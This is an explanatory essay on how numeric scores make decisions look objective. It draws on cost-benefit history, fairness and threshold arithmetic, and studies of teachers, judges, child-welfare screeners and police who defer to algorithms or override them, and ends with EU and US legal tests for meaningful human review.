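Daston and Galison studied scientific atlases, books of pictures that taught readers what a normal skeleton or a particular plant looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose or composed a typical specimen and were proud of the judgement this took. In the later nineteenth century, scientists came to fear that such judgement was biased by their own hopes and theories. They turned to photographs and self-recording instruments, following an ideal that Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity, which requires the scientist not to intervene between nature and the picture.

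This ideal was different from accuracy. Many paintings resembled their subjects more closely than early photographs did, if only because painters used colour. Daston and Galison write that the camera was attractive because it apparently eliminated human agency. Somebody still had to choose which specimen to photograph and from what angle.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials and professions adopted strict quantitative rules mainly in response to political and social pressure. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) illustrates this with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they asked few hard questions about its figures. A 1936 law required the benefits of any flood-control project to exceed its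 costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent representatives to hearings to challenge the Corps's calculations, and the Corps had to spell out its methods. Twenty-five years after *Trust in Numbers*, Porter added that the engineers adopted these calculations reluctantly. They had their own ideas about where to build, but answered their critics "with the pose that it was all a matter of calculation".

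A dispute over the Kings River in California showed the limits of this answer. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build the same dam. A presidential directive assigned the project according to whether the dam would do more for flood control or for irrigation. But the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Each agency could say that its figure came from a rule, but the choice of rule determined who won. The government eventually moved towards uniform methods, which made it easier for one agency to reproduce another's result, but somebody still had to choose those methods.

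Porter describes the influence of cost-benefit analysts as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Others let the analysts shape important decisions because they assume the rules leave the analysts no choice. A profession that people already trust has less need to appear bound by rules. According to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, high-energy physicists rely heavily on what they know of one another, and formal objectivity is secondary among them.

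A benefits official is more like the engineers than the physicists, because claimants may suspect prejudice and politicians favouritism. With a score, the official can reply that the decision was not personal. That answers a complaint about discretion, but the claimant's complaint may be that the decision was wrong.

### From a precise number to a justified decision

Someone who sees a score may reason like this:

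1. The software produced a precise number.
2. It applied the same rule to everyone.
3. So the number is impartial.
4. So it is right.
5. So the decision based on it is justified.

A precise number can rest on very little evidence. If 30 of 41 similar past claimants were overpaid, the software can display 73.2 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 84 percent, and the decimal place reflects only how the developer rounded the figure. A precise number may not be reproducible either. An ordinary classifier gives the same score each time for the same data, but a language model prompted for its confidence may give a different figure the second time.

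Software often does calculate everyone's score by the same rule, so no official adjusts a score for a friend at that stage. However, officials may still choose which claims to run through the software, what to enter, and what to do with the result. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment by Green and colleagues in which people estimated defendants' risk of reoffending with the help of a score. The participants were biased against certain kinds of defendant and so amplified the algorithm's bias. Developers also use discretion when they design the software, and one questionable choice can affect every claimant.

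A uniform rule is impartial only in the sense that it treats identical inputs identically, and it can still burden some people more than others for reasons unrelated to its purpose. If the software raises the score of anyone who has missed two appointments, people who depend on an unreliable bus will score higher on average than people with cars, even if the office has overpaid both groups equally often.

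Even a completely impartial process can give the wrong answer. A lottery is impartial, but it would be a terrible way to find overpayments. Knowing that the software followed its rule isn't enough to establish that a score is correct, because that depends on the score's calibration and discrimination.

Even a correct score doesn't determine what the office should do. If a claimant has a 60 percent chance of having been overpaid, the office might send a letter, arrange an interview or suddenly stop the payments. Some people would also object to certain uses of a score however accurate it was, such as imprisoning a person for a crime that people like them often go on to commit. Whether to accept that objection is a question of values, which measuring the software's accuracy can't answer.

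### The choices inside a score

Before any official sees a score, its developer has to decide what to predict. The benefits office may care about fraud, but its records may list only overpayments, many of which come from honest mistakes or the office's own errors. Software trained on those records could predict overpayment well, but an official who took its output for a fraud score would suspect many honest people. COMPAS, a tool used in American courts, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Crimes that nobody discovers leave no record, so the developer of a tool like this has to predict a recorded event, such as a new arrest.

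The choice of records also affects the score. Suppose a town has two districts, each with 1,000 claimants, and the office has overpaid 50 people in each. It has investigated 400 randomly chosen claimants in the north and found 20 overpayments, and 100 randomly chosen claimants in the south and found 5. A developer who divides the overpayments found by the total number of claimants gets 2 percent for the north and 0.5 percent for the south, so northern claimants look four times as risky. A developer who divides by the number of claimants investigated gets 5 percent for both. Both calculations are precise and reproducible, and both apply the same formula to each district. If the office uses the first to choose future investigations, it will keep finding more overpayments in the north, which will seem to confirm the score.

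The developer must also decide which errors to compare when checking whether the score is fair. In the table, software flags claimants in two groups of 1,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 500 | 200 |
| **Flagged and really overpaid** | 300 | 120 |
| **Overpaid but not flagged** | 100 | 160 |
| **Correctly paid but flagged** | 200 | 80 |
| **Correctly paid and not flagged** | 400 | 640 |
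| **Share of flags that are right** | 60% | 60% |
| **Share of correctly paid people flagged** | 33% | 11% |

The office can defend the software by pointing out that a flag is right 60 percent of the time in both groups. A correctly paid person in group A can reply, also correctly, that they were three times as likely to be flagged as a correctly paid person in group B. Raising the score needed for a flag in group A would reduce its false alarms, but flags would no longer be right equally often in both groups. When overpayment is more common in one group than the other, an imperfect score generally can't give both groups equally accurate flags and equal false alarm rates.

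Barot reports that a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS overestimated the risk of some defendants in a way that discriminated by ethnicity. Whether a score treats groups fairly can depend on how one compares them, and people can't decide from the score alone which comparison matters more.

### Where to set the threshold

Someone also has to decide how high a score must be before the office acts. Let *p* be the chance that a claimant was overpaid. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, stopping payments to someone who was entitled to them. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, continuing to overpay someone. Both costs are relative to the correct decision.

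If the office stops the payments, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Stopping the payments is better when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If a false alarm is 9 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. The earlier engine-fire calculation used the same formula. It treated a missed fire as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so the pilot should shut down the engine when the chance of a fire exceeds 1 in 11.

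Suppose that 1,000 claimants each have a well-calibrated score of 0.6 for the probability that they are being overpaid. Stopping every payment would wrongly stop about 400, while stopping none would continue about 600 overpayments. The office's finance director and an adviser to claimants could accept these figures and still disagree about how serious each kind of error is.

| | Finance director | Claimants' adviser |
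|---|---|---|
| **Cost of a false alarm** | 1 | 9 |
| **Cost of a miss** | 9 | 1 |
| **Threshold** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Total cost of stopping all payments** | 400 | 3,600 |
| **Total cost of stopping none** | 5,400 | 600 |
| **Better decision** | Stop | Continue |

Both accept the score of 0.6 and apply the formula correctly, but they reach opposite decisions. Better discrimination would narrow the dispute by moving more claimants' scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, where the two agree. Between those figures, an official who says "the score was 0.6, so we had to stop the payments" has adopted the finance director's values without saying so. A threshold of 0.5 is no more neutral than the others, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

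The formula makes assumptions of its own. It allows only two options, but the office could also ask for a bank statement, which might well be the best response to a score of 0.6. It also adds up losses that fall on different people. An overpayment costs the public a little money, while a wrongful stop may cost one family its rent. Someone who thinks no family should lose its income without a hearing would reject any threshold for stopping payments automatically.

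### The teacher experiment

Teachers who review a mark can have an obvious error in front of them and still not fully correct it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether this depends on who supposedly gave the mark. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the 5 was too harsh and should have been an 8. For the others, only one was right, so the 5 was too lenient and should have been a 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

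The researchers measured the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

| Original mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Difference after adjustment (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh** | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| **Too lenient** | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI system had given it stayed further from the fair mark. The published 22 percent increase in this gap is adjusted for the teachers' characteristics and location. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 marks, or about 14 percent. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction, but an average gap can't show whether fewer teachers corrected the mark or they made smaller corrections.

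The label made no clear difference for lenient marks, although the data don't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a test combining all the teachers, the AI label's effect did differ between harsh and lenient marks.

Teachers were further from the fair mark in the lenient cases, regardless of who had supposedly given the lenient mark. Some may have thought 2 out of 10 was too severe. In setting the fair mark, the researchers assumed that each answer is worth two marks and that nothing else counts, but some teachers commented that illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances should affect a grade. The fair mark is reproducible and involves no discretion, but it reflects one view of what a grade is for.

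The researchers' explanation is less certain than the result. Megalokonomou says in the Monash article that when an AI system is strict, "people read that as competence". But the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. On average, they rated the AI system as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh. The difference was smaller for harsh marks, but this seems to be because strictness made the colleague look worse. A harsh colleague got lower ratings than a lenient one, while the AI system's ratings were nearly the same either way.

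Using a statistical analysis, Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability. They call this part of the evidence suggestive, and it is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings for the AI system. The teachers also didn't have much general faith in automated grading. Their average answer to whether AI can grade fairly was almost exactly zero on a scale from −5 to +5. They may have assumed that the AI system was following a strict marking scheme they hadn't seen, but the experiment didn't test this.

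The Monash article also emphasises that younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI mark. The estimated effect was larger in those groups, but the paper itself cautions that some of the differences could be due to chance.

### How much of the effect comes from the number

All the teachers saw the same 5 out of 10, so the experiment isolates the effect of the AI label and doesn't measure the effect of the number. The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described earlier, also varied only the label. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, likewise showed 372 Danish physicians equally accurate information about urinary infections, presented either as an AI prediction or as a dipstick test.

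In the experiments described in the previous section, Rezaeian and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues came closer to isolating the number's effect by comparing AI advice with and without a score. They measured trust and accuracy, but not whether the number made the final decision look fairer or harder to dispute.

There is little direct evidence that a number by itself makes a decision look objective. The claim rests mainly on Porter's history and on how easily people confuse the different meanings of "objective". To test it properly, researchers could give participants the same recommendation in four versions, attributed to a person or to an AI system and expressed in words or as a number. They could then ask how impartial and how correct the decision seemed, and let participants overturn it.

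People don't always defer to a machine's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Radiologists have other evidence and a professional reputation, so a number may matter less to them than to an official who has neither.

### A match treated as proof

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes an arrest that police based on a software match. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St Louis. A detective took a blurred image of one attacker, whose face was partly covered by a hood and a surgical mask, and ran it through a program that searches more than 250,000 mug shots. According to its manual, the program needed a high-quality image. The search returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent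 connection to the scene. Under the city's policy, such results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to base a decision on them alone.

Eight months after the attack, police showed the guard six photographs. He had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He first leaned towards another man, then chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had removed an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge later ruled that prosecutors couldn't use the identification, and they dropped the charges in March 2024.

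The guard's choice was partly a product of the match, though it may have looked like independent confirmation. The psychologist Gary Wells pointed out to the Post that software that searches for similar faces will tend to find people whom a witness could also mistake for the attacker. The witness and the software are then likely to make the same error, much as the reviewer in the first section misreads the same cases as the aid.

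The Post does not report a similarity score for Gatlin, so his case shows police treating a match as proof but doesn't show the effect of a number. In a different case, a police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Facial recognition software looks for the most similar faces in its database whether or not the attacker is there, and as the earlier false-match example showed, a match from a large search may prove little. The software compared every photograph in the same way, but the detective still chose which image to submit and which of the suggested people to pursue, and the database contained only people the police had already arrested.

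Investigators' choices can also depend on how software presents its results. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the software listed the print first.

The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified", without mentioning the software. A lawyer from the Innocence Project, a group that works on wrongful convictions, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who leave the software out of a warrant request are hiding the unreliable step of the investigation. A judge who doesn't know that a program suggested the suspect has no reason to ask how good the image was.

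The Post found that 15 of 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Those departments aren't a random sample, and the records don't establish how many of the arrests were mistaken. As of January 2025, the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* later counted at least 14. Police also credit the technology with helping to solve difficult cases, including the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, where investigators collected a great deal of other evidence.

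### What uniform rules and stated numbers are good for

Personal discretion can be worse than a crude rule. Porter imagines a tax system in which experts decide what each person ought to pay. They might do better than the rules, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Similarly, an official who decides benefit claims by instinct can favour an acquaintance or penalise an accent. Software keeps those two biases out of its score if its inputs exclude acquaintance, accent and the official's own impressions.

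The history of the Corps of Engineers gives this defence some support. Once the engineers said they built only what the calculations justified, their opponents could hold them to that standard in hearings and legal actions. The opponents rarely won, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend its discretion. Porter's account doesn't measure how much political favouritism this prevented. The section "When a reviewer should overrule a score" discusses whether rules also make more accurate decisions than experts.

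A number is also easier to audit than a hunch. An auditor can compare past scores with what investigators later found, or change the address on a claim and run the software again to see whether the score changes. An official can't reliably judge the same claim a second time as if it were new. In the town with two districts, an auditor who checked a random sample of claims from each would find that the north was no riskier than the south.

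Publishing the threshold would let people dispute the values behind it, including claimants who would struggle to challenge the software itself. If *t* is the threshold, the formula implies that the office treats a miss as (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm. An office that stops payments at a score of 0.2 is acting as if one missed overpayment were as bad as four wrongful stops, even if nobody there ever made that judgement.

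These advantages depend on what the office discloses. Porter notes that legal company accounts can be thoroughly misleading, and that many of their numbers don't mean what they appear to mean. An office could publish an accurate score without saying which records it came from. It could also omit the score, as the police omitted the software from their complaint against Gatlin, and then nobody outside would know there was anything to audit.

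## When a reviewer should overrule a score

An auditor can judge a score by how often it proves right over thousands of claims, but a reviewer has to decide one claim and may know something about it that the software doesn't. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, and an observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should expect him to stay at home however good the formula's record is, because nearly all of that record comes from people without broken legs.

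A reviewer may know a relevant fact that nobody gave the system, or see that the whole case is unlike those the system learned from. A formula for predicting cinema visits based on professors in large cities would be a poor guide to a professor who lives 50 miles from the nearest cinema.

How far a new fact should move the estimate depends on how much more common that fact is with one outcome than with the other. Suppose the formula gives a 90 percent chance that the professor will go, or odds of 9 to 1, and newly broken legs are 50 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. Dividing the odds by 50 gives 0.18 to 1, or a chance of about 15 percent. This calculation is valid only if the formula hasn't already taken the leg into account.

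### Experts see too many broken legs

Meehl's book is better known for its evidence against relying on experts. He found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, that compared clinicians with statistical rules. In all but one, the rules did about as well as the clinicians or better.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those made by rules, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent. The experts' experience made little difference. Experts did relatively worse when their evidence included an interview, although an interview seems a good way to learn unusual facts that a rule leaves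 out, such as a broken leg.

Most of this evidence compares an expert with a rule, but a reviewer sees the rule's answer and can choose to change it only when they know better. That should give the reviewer an advantage, but in 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts with this freedom find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones.

Suppose a rule answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 800 right, and a reviewer reverses 100 of its answers. Each reversal either removes an error or adds one.

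| Reversals that are right | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 of 100 (chosen at random)** | 20 | 80 | 260 |
| **40 of 100** | 40 | 60 | 220 |
| **50 of 100** | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| **70 of 100** | 70 | 30 | 160 |

The reviewer in the second row finds errors at twice the rate of someone choosing at random, but still makes the results worse. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reversal is worthwhile only when the rule is more likely wrong than right in that case. The more accurate the rule, the harder that is to achieve. If the rule is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer has to find errors at ten times the random rate for their reversals to correct as many mistakes as they introduce.

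### A faulty score in child welfare

The comparisons with experts generally assume that the rule receives correct information. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania accidentally tested what happens when it doesn't. In August 2016, the county began giving call workers at its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflected the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report about them. The workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible neglect or abuse, which means sending someone to investigate. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

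A fault caused some database queries to return zero instead of the true value, so the software calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with corrected inputs and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

| Referrals | Screened in |
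|---|---|
| **All those labelled mandatory** | 66% |
| **Labelled mandatory by mistake** | 57% |
| **Displayed score of 11 to 15, lower than it should have been** | almost 60% |
| **Other referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15** | about 30% |

Workers were therefore less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they apparently didn't know about the fault. They could still hear the allegation and open the county's records, which contained the correct information. They also hadn't ignored the software, since the share of cases they screened in rose from 58 percent before it arrived to 71 percent afterwards among those whose corrected score called for the mandatory label.

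The corrected score is only another estimate, so agreement with it doesn't prove that the workers were right. Investigators' findings are better evidence. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, and for 15 percent of the others. But nobody investigated the families that workers had screened out, so these figures can't measure how many children the workers missed.

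The workers were also better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they screened in families with exaggerated scores about as often as families with accurate ones. They screened in 57 percent of the families with a mistaken mandatory label, which may have swayed some of those decisions because rejecting it took extra work. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to accept ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

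All the Allegheny workers in the study's early months had learned the job, or at least the county's way of doing it, before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work with the software already in place would do as well. Earlier evidence on deskilling does not answer that question either.

### Kentucky's bail judges

Judges in Kentucky decide whether a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the state has used a formula to assess defendants' risk since 1976. In June 2011, it recommended that judges not require money from lower-risk defendants.

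In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the reform changed the kind of bail judges set but only slightly raised the share of defendants released before trial. Even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The releases also meant that more defendants missed court or committed crimes before trial.

The fading could mean that judges had learned when the recommendations were wrong, but their experience showed them only one kind of mistake. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can't observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Someone who learns only from the visible mistakes will come to think that leniency fails more often than it does.

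The economist Albright used the same reform to study why recommendations influence judges. The formula already existed before June 2011, so the recommendations added no new prediction about any defendant. They still increased lenient bail by 50 percent, which should not have happened if judges cared only about predictions. Albright argues that a visible mistake has milder consequences for a judge who has followed official advice. Judges may also have learned from the advice how much risk the state was willing to accept, which would have a similar effect.

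If judges' desire to avoid blame explains the result, they may also fail to override a score when they should, because they would have the same motive to follow the recommendation even after learning an important fact that the score didn't account for.

Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Some of these overrides may have been justified, because defendants with the same score can differ in ways that matter. But unless good reasons to override were more common among the Black defendants, judges were readier to override a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black.

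Overrides only partly explain why the racial gap in detention widened after the reform. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of this work, judges in counties with more white residents also followed the recommendations more often. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities once she allowed for different trends between regions. That adjustment would remove at least some of the difference between counties, which may be why the two researchers reached different conclusions. In Allegheny, by contrast, the gap between Black and white children's screening rates narrowed slightly.

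The Kentucky results don't show how accurate the overrides were. Measuring that would require knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Economists studying bail elsewhere in the United States estimated this using the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those defendants shows roughly what similar defendants in jail would have done if released.

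On that estimate, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. Giving every judge the same freedom to override therefore lets the mistakes of most judges offset the gains from the skilled ones.

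### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers can also be biased towards accepting recommendations that fit a stereotype, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. They tested for it in the Netherlands, using predictions about teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted.

In their first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second, with 904, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the prediction made no clear difference.

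A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have been less selective to begin with, but it is hard to tell without a similar test from before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence in this work therefore comes from the general public, although officials are the people who would use such advice.

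An office that required a reason only for overrides would miss this bias, which occurs when a reviewer accepts the advice. A reviewer might look hard for an innocent explanation in one claimant's file and not open another's. The pattern of decisions would be unfair even if every reason the reviewer wrote down were true.

### What justifies an override

A reason for overruling a score is good if it would change the estimate once the software took it into account properly. Three kinds of reason meet this test, and they justify different responses.

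| Reason | What the reviewer needs to establish | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing information** | The fact is true, the score doesn't include it, and it bears on the outcome | Raising or lowering the estimate |
| **A known fault** | The fault affected this score | Correcting the score, or disregarding it if nobody can correct it |
| **A case outside the system's range** | The case differs from the training cases in a way that matters | Giving the score little weight and deciding on other evidence |

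When a case is unlike those the software learned from, the reviewer usually can't tell which way the score is wrong, as they could if a formula predicted a trip to the cinema for a man who had just broken his leg. If software learned from adults' scans, its low score for a child's scan may be unreliable, but that isn't evidence that the child is ill. The radiologist should read the scan as though there were no score. Allegheny County's child welfare screening software applied a simple version of this rule by showing no score for the 7.5 percent of referrals with too little information.

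A wrong prediction does not necessarily mean that a system is faulty, since even a well-calibrated score is sometimes followed by the opposite result. People nevertheless tend to abandon a system after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that studies find this aversion mainly when people predict future behaviour, where even the best possible forecast is often wrong. In Allegheny, by contrast, the database queries that returned zeros were a fault because they made the score differ from what the model should have calculated.

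A reviewer can also reject a recommendation without disputing the score. The Allegheny score estimates risk, but a call worker also has to consider whether the county has just investigated the same family. A second visit may achieve nothing even if the score is accurate.

### Why doubt alone is weak grounds

A reviewer may feel that a score is wrong without being able to explain why. The calculation for the broken leg also shows how much weight that feeling deserves. Suppose a reviewer doubts 40 percent of the scores that point to the wrong outcome and 30 percent of those that point to the right one. Their doubt carries some information, but it lowers the probability that a score points to the right outcome only from 90 percent to 87 percent (odds of 9 to 1 become 6.75 to 1). The broken leg lowered the same 90 percent to 15 percent.

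Doubt can also come from things that have nothing to do with the outcome, such as a recent case in the news or the claimant's accent. A reviewer can't easily tell whether a doubt comes from something like this or from something relevant. If the reviewer states the fact behind the doubt, a colleague can check whether it is true and whether the office treated it the same way in other cases.

The best argument for heeding an unexplained doubt is that experienced people notice things they can't put into words. A call worker might hear something in a caller's voice that never reaches the database. Ten percent of judges beat the algorithm, which suggests that some people do have useful knowledge of their own. But a judge in the other 90 percent may have felt just as sure. When a clinician claimed that a case felt different, Meehl's answer was to count how often the clinician had been right when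 they felt that way. "What counts as meaningful human review" covers how an organisation could keep such a count.

For now, doubt about a score is a better reason to look for facts than to reverse a decision. The reviewer can call back, open the old records or ask what information the software used. If the search turns up nothing, the doubt deserves little weight.

### A high score with an explanation

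Suppose a benefits office stops payments when its software scores the chance of an overpayment at 0.8 or more. A claimant scores 0.85, mainly because she has changed address four times in a year. In past cases, people who moved a lot had often failed to report a new partner or a lower rent, so the software learned to treat frequent moves as a warning sign.

The reviewer finds letters from the council's housing department in the claimant's file. After a fire destroyed her flat, the council moved her family between four temporary homes and told the benefits office each address and rent. The software has counted the moves correctly, but the usual reason that moves predict overpayment doesn't apply to her.

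Before overruling the score, the reviewer should check whether it already accounts for the council's placements. If it does, lowering the estimate again would count the same fact twice. Suppose the software's inputs include only the number of addresses. The reviewer reruns the claim as though the claimant had moved once, and the score falls to 0.25.

That figure is still only a rough guide, because a family in temporary housing may differ from one that has moved once for other reasons. The office's records provide a more direct comparison. Suppose it has checked 60 families whom the council placed in temporary housing after an emergency, and found that it had overpaid 6 of them. That suggests a risk of about 10 percent. With so few families, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 20 percent, but even the top of that range is far below 85.

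A score that is calibrated overall can still be far too high for a small group, such as families in emergency housing. A reviewer may therefore still have a valid objection when a supervisor correctly points out that the software has an excellent record and that 85 percent of claimants with this score were overpaid. The same objection would apply to a score of 0.95 if it depended on the same four moves.

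The letters would be a weaker reason to overrule the score if other evidence supported it. Suppose rerunning the claim with one address had lowered the score only to 0.78, because an employer's records showed wages the claimant hadn't declared. The fire would explain her moves but not the wages. The score would be just below the office's limit, but continuing the payments without asking about the wages would be careless. The reviewer could ask her for payslips before deciding.

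In the original case, the reviewer should continue the payments and record the reason, such as "all four moves were council placements after a fire, confirmed by housing letters". Writing "score seems too high" would give a colleague nothing to check, and "she sounded honest on the phone" would be little better, given how poorly experts did with interviews. If the same reason keeps appearing, the developer can add council placements to the software's inputs and retrain it. The score would then already reflect the fire and the four temporary homes, so they would no longer justify overruling it.

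## What counts as meaningful human review

The reviewer who continued the claimant's payments after the fire could read her file, rerun the software and overrule its score. An official with two minutes per claim and a supervisor who questions every override could hardly have done the same. Both reviewers' offices can say that a human makes the final decision, so a law that requires human review needs a way to tell the two kinds of review apart.

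### Three legal tests

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, policing and public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret and override its output and stop the system. The provider must also enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

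These duties don't apply yet. They would have begun for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| **Listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits** | 2 December 2027 |
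| **Regulated products, such as many medical devices** | 2 August 2028 |
| **Older systems intended for public authorities** | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the first two dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using its old hiring software indefinitely without meeting Article 14. The amendment also softened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

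Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's consent.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee give every output token approval. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

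In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies it to lenders. The court held that calculating this score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a loan. Otherwise a rejected applicant might have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that the lender made the decision, and the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

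*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this test applies to the whole process of granting a loan. Even if a bank employee has full power to depart from the score, the decision can count as automated if it still depends decisively on the score. An organisation could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under the GDPR.

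The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a looser test in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS risk score, and Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the software had calculated it because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether a person goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

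The court required the score to come with written warnings that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that studies have questioned whether it overstates the risk of minority defendants. The judge must also be told that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that it was not designed for sentencing. These are reasons to doubt COMPAS scores in general, but they would not help a judge work out whether Loomis's score was wrong. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to satisfy, because a judge who has already seen a high score can usually find something else in the file to support a long sentence.

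The three tests cover different parts of what a reviewer needs. The AI Act mentions skill and authority but requires time and independent evidence only if "necessary support" includes them. The GDPR guidelines add a requirement for independent evidence. *Loomis* requires the judge to give reasons but leaves the judge unable to check the calculation. None sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

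### Who must prevent automation bias, and how to prove it

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, training and the consequences of a mistake. A software company can't stop a hospital from giving each radiologist too many scans, for example. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty to provide competent, trained and supported staff should include making them aware of the bias.

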